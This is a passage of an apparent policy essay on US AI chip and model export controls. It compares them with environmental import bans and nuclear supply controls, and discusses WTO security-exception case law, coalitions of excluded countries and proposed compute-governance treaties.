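His minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, was meanwhile answering allegations that smugglers were sending Nvidia chips through Malaysia to China. The Edge Malaysia reports that he promised to comply with multilateral export controls. The word "multilateral" was a careful choice, since the American rules are unilateral. But in July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips, and in its October trade agreement with the United States it promised to cooperate on export controls.

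Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had ambitious plans for data centres and the money to buy chips, negotiated deals that left them better off than the framework's standard cap would have.

Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Egypt and Ethiopia have stated their positions mainly through BRICS, the group they form with Russia, India, China, Iran and the UAE. BRICS leaders called carbon border charges a form of protectionism in 2024 and again in 2025. At their September 2026 summit they adopted the 140-point *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), which expressed serious concern about unilateral tariff and non-tariff measures that conflict with WTO rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026). The passages on AI quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access* (2026) are milder. They ask for "accessibility of AI resources" and a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem",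 and mention neither the United States nor export controls. India and the UAE depend on American licences and so had reason to prefer that wording, though there is no public evidence that they insisted on it.

Broader groups have used similar language. In Havana in September 2023 the Group of 77 and China, which includes most developing countries, rejected technological monopolies and said that states that dominate information technology should not use their position to hold back other countries' development. This statement is the closest they have come to a joint protest, but it came before the tiers and does not mention chips. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The resolution, which more than 140 countries sponsored, called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment.

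At India's AI summit in February 2026, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned that control of algorithms and digital infrastructure by a few amounted to domination. The summit's declaration, which the United States and China endorsed, promoted wider access to AI on voluntary terms. The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, and its listed subjects include gaps in AI capacity but not export controls.

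There is no known joint protest by developing countries against either the diffusion framework or the June directive. Individual governments, especially in Africa, may have objected in statements that attracted little notice abroad. Governments had little time to organise, because the framework lasted four months without taking full effect and the directive lasted less than three weeks. Those in the framework's second tier also had a reason to stay quiet, because each was asking the same department in Washington for chips.

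## Where does the comparison with AI restrictions hold, and where does it fail?

The countries that fought the shrimp embargo and the palm oil phase-out wanted to sell to a rich market, whereas the countries shut out by American chip and model controls want to buy from one. This changes who gains in the restricting country, what the excluded countries can do and which legal defence applies. Controls on nuclear supplies are a closer precedent.

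| | Environmental import measures | AI chip and model controls | Nuclear supply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the stronger country withholds | Its market | Chips and models | Reactors, fuel and know-how |
| Who loses at home | Importers and shoppers | Chip makers and AI developers | Reactor builders |
| How an excluded country can qualify | Change how it produces | Negotiate, and stop resale to China | Accept inspections |
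| Main harm abroad | Lost income | Lost capability | Lost capability |
| WTO defence | Article XX | Article XXI | Article XXI |
| Treaty promise of access | None | None | Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

### Who gains at home

Chip makers opposed the controls because they lose sales, but American companies that buy chips may gain. Under a January 2026 rule, companies that want to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 must certify that the United States has enough supply and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). China's rare earth quotas favoured Chinese factories in a similar way. The American rule also serves a security purpose, which is hard to separate from the commercial advantage.

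Limits on open-weight models would benefit companies that sell access to closed ones, because free models compete with paid ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which said that AI companies had "no moat" to keep rivals out. A ban on open models would give them that protection. The benefit is hypothetical so far, because the 2025 diffusion framework exempted open-weight models.

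### Lost income and lost capability

An exporter shut out of one market can usually sell in another at a lower price. In 2018–19, for example, other buyers paid about 30 per cent less than Americans for Indian wild shrimp. But if only one company makes a chip and it refuses to sell, the buyer may be unable to get an equivalent at any price.

Under the diffusion framework's chip caps, an ordinary company in a second-tier country could not have trained a model with 10^26 operations, the size at which the framework's controls on weights began. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a long training run. At that rate, the 1,700 or so chips that a company could import without using its country's allowance would have needed nearly five years. The whole national allowance of about 50,000 would have needed two months, so a government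 willing to give one project every chip could still have trained such a model.

Many poor countries, however, face bigger obstacles than getting an American licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud centres, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. Shortages of money, electricity and skilled staff would keep most of the others out of large-scale training even if Washington lifted every control.

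Excluded countries can also use Chinese models. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. A country that downloads such a model gets a weaker tool, but no foreign government can switch it off. Losing access to the American models also harms a country's defences less than one might expect, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

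### How panels read the security exception

Article XI of the GATT prohibits restrictions on exports as well as imports, so refusing export licences for chips breaches it unless an exception applies. The United States relies on Article XXI. Paragraph (b) lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

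Unlike Article XX, Article XXI has no chapeau, so it does not expressly bar disguised restrictions on trade. During the drafting in 1947, an American delegate warned that if the exception were too broad, "countries will put on measures which really have a commercial purpose". *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints his remarks with the 2019 panel report in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, the first ruling on the article.

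Ukraine had complained that Russia stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia said that the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party, argued that no tribunal could judge a government's view of its own security. China and the European Union disagreed, though China urged "extreme caution". The panel asked four questions:

1. Does the case fit one of the three situations? The panel decides this for itself. An emergency means armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify.
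2. Did the government act during the emergency?
3. Has it stated its essential security interests in good faith? The further the situation is from war, the more precise the government must be.
4. Could the measure plausibly protect those interests? If so, the government alone decides whether it is necessary.

Russia passed on every point, yet *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives for the same transit bans. So a measure with a commercial purpose can pass the test if its security purpose is believable. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no plausible link between the break and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari sports coverage.

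The American steel and aluminium tariffs failed at an earlier stage. *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022) explains that American officials had argued imports were weakening the economy and aimed to raise domestic mills' capacity use to 80 per cent. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each complained, and the same three panelists ruled for all of them in December 2022. *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置* (Kobayashi 小林), a study on the Japanese trade ministry's website, reports that the panel required an emergency at least comparable in gravity to war. Excess steel capacity fell short of that. Later that month a different panel rejected the same defence for an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China", although it accepted that relations had worsened.

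Chip controls on China are easier to defend than steel tariffs. The United States can argue that the chips indirectly supply the Chinese armed forces, and it would not then need to prove an emergency. That argument is strong when the buyer is a laboratory that designs weapons, but weaker when it is a company that runs a shopping website. To defend controls on Malaysia or Kenya, the United States would have to rely on the risk of resale to China. The June 2026 directive, which also shut out Canadians, is the hardest to fit into any of the three situations. No panel has ruled on any of these measures.

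### The American view that governments judge for themselves

The United States maintains that Article XXI is "self-judging", meaning that a government's decision to invoke it settles the matter. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), American lawyers kept to this view in the steel case but also argued in their closing statements that an emergency existed. The complainants objected that the argument came late.

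In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States asked members to adopt its view of the security exceptions as the official interpretation for goods, services and intellectual property. If a government invoked an exception, a tribunal "would not review that invocation" and would only record it, according to the text quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). Under the American approach, an injured country could bring only a non-violation claim, a complaint that a lawful measure has taken away a benefit the country had reason to expect. Winning can bring compensation but does not oblige the other government to withdraw the measure.

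This interpretation would protect other governments too. China says its licences for rare earth exports serve national security, and under it the United States could no longer challenge that claim before a panel. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members took no decision on reform in October 2026.

The existing case law gives complainants little practical help. WTO members have adopted only the transit report, because the losing governments appealed the others to the Appellate Body, which lacks the judges to hear them. In September the United States blocked appointments to that body for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A Malaysian victory over chips would therefore probably have no more effect than China's victory over steel.

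### Is access to a model a good or a service?

A physical chip is a good. A user in Nairobi who queries a model running in Virginia seems to be buying a service. Model weights that a customer downloads could be either.

Whether access to a model counts as a good or a service matters because the WTO's agreement on services has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in GATT Article XI. It mainly protects foreign suppliers from the government of the country where they sell, but a Kenyan customer refused access to an American model is a foreign buyer. If access is a service, Kenya might have no rule to invoke, in which case the United States would not need the security exception.

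In 1998 WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they repeatedly renewed the promise without agreeing on what those transmissions were. In 2018 Indonesia acted on its own and listed downloaded software in its tariff schedule, at a rate of zero. The promise has now lapsed, but the US Trade Representative says that the United States and more than a dozen other members will make the commitment among themselves.

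### The nuclear precedent

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear materials. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

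In 1974 India, which had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common limits on sales. Developing countries inside the treaty objected that the exporters were changing its terms by withholding sensitive technology even from countries that accepted inspections. The Non-Aligned Movement, which includes most developing countries, has complained of "undue restrictions" at successive treaty conferences. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly voted 78 to 53 to adopt a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology that took up this complaint.

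The suppliers have a strong reply, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Iraq belonged to the treaty while it ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's case shows that inspections can fail, but it doesn't show that every refused buyer wanted a bomb.

The countries that opposed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not remain a bloc. In the early 1970s the Brazilian diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro described the treaty as part of an attempt to freeze the distribution of world power. Brazil joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996 and the treaty two years later, and Argentina had joined both slightly earlier. India obtained an exemption from the group's rules in 2008 without signing the treaty. Between 2016 and 2018 India joined three other export control groups, which cover missiles,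 conventional arms and dual-use goods, and chemical and biological materials.

AI chips, like nuclear equipment, are hard to make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply, and excluded buyers would have fewer alternatives. Model weights are different, because anyone with a copy can make another, and inspectors cannot measure a stock of them as they can with uranium.

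### Where the environmental comparison fits better

Some AI rules do restrict sales into a market. Under the EU's AI Act, a company in Suran that sells European employers software for screening job applicants will have to show that it meets the rules for high-risk systems, as will its European competitors. If this costs each company €100,000, a German seller with 1,000 customers spends €100 per customer, while the Suran company, with 20 European customers, spends €5,000. Small exporters complained of the same cost disadvantage under food and forest rules, and it can arise without any protectionist motive.

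Gomes notes that the Act also presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. Like the tuna and shrimp rules, this threshold is based on how a product was made, but the amount of training also strongly affects what the product can do.

For now the threshold mostly affects American and Chinese developers, and the US government has made the loudest accusation of protectionism. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, he said, discriminated against American technology. The evidence of a protectionist motive is weak. In July 2025 the chief executive of Mistral, the French developer with the most to gain from a barrier, signed an open letter asking the EU to delay the Act for two years.

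Bans on foreign models are more open to the charge of disguised protectionism. In early 2025 Italy blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek over data protection, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. That March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled and suggested that the United States and its allies ban models produced in China. OpenAI sells a competing product, so it stood to gain from a ban, as the bootleggers did from Sunday closing laws. Its concerns about privacy and security may still be sound. China requires public chatbots to register with the authorities, and people there cannot lawfully use the main American ones.

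### Rival predictions about coalitions

Four outcomes are plausible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Prediction | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded countries unite, as many did against CBAM | A joint protest that names chip controls, or a WTO complaint that many of them join | The 2021 UN vote, which was not about AI |
| Each country bargains alone | More individual licences, and buyers adopting American security rules | Gulf chip deals, Malaysia's export permits, India in Pax Silica |
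| They demand a treaty that guarantees access | Governments offering inspections in return for chips | Proposals from researchers |
| They turn to Chinese suppliers | Governments running public services on Chinese chips and models | Capable Chinese open-weight models |

Individual bargaining has the most support at present. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the Emirati company G42 announced a scheme in February 2026 to secure American AI infrastructure across Pax Silica. This resembles Brazil's path from critic to supplier. The US government also has a programme to promote AI exports, and Winter-Levy and Tawil argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that it should serve American strategy, not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If the government did so, access would come with more political conditions,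 which could give buyers a shared grievance.

Other disputes divide the excluded countries. China has asked for a WTO panel on Indian tariffs on information technology goods, according to the WTO's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures*. At the meeting where members considered this request, Colombia spoke for 130 members that want the Appellate Body restored. Developing countries can evidently cooperate on general rules while competing over technology.

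The design of any future agreement on computing power would affect these predictions. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT, under which only countries with certified regulation of advanced AI could import the best chips. If Suran passed the necessary laws and accepted inspections, it could buy them. Suran would then be judged on its conduct instead of its alliances, which is what the shrimp complainants won in 1998. Whether Suran found the agreement fair would depend on who wrote the standard, how much compliance cost and whether suppliers had to sell to it once it qualified.

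The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter. Members could sell chips only with authorisation and tracking, and would normally refuse sales to non-members. These rules would give outsiders a strong reason to join, but also a shared grievance if the founders set the terms without them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would add limits on how many chips factories may produce. If buyers then competed on price, the richest would get most of the chips, unless the agreement reserved some for poorer countries.

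For developing countries, one advantage of these two proposals over current controls is that they would also limit training in the countries that lead in AI. Article XXI, unlike Article XX(g), does not require a country that restricts trade to impose restrictions at home as well. If the United States asked others to forgo large training runs while its own companies continued them, it would invite the objection that Brazil made to the NPT.

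Better verification could make conditional access more practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, but give them no way to do so. This is one reason the United States has restricted whole countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips with built-in mechanisms that would let buyers prove they were complying with a licence. In March 2026, a House committee passed a chip security bill that would require exported chips to confirm their location. A Malaysian data centre could then show that its chips had not gone to China, but it would have to trust hardware designed by American companies and overseen by an American agency.

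Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts controls built into hardware but opposes restricting open-weight models unless users have a governed alternative. He argues that such restrictions would push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services, and he wants an international body with a role like the IAEA's. He does not speak for Brazil's national government. If that government, or India's, demanded inspections together with guaranteed access, that would be the best evidence yet for the treaty prediction.
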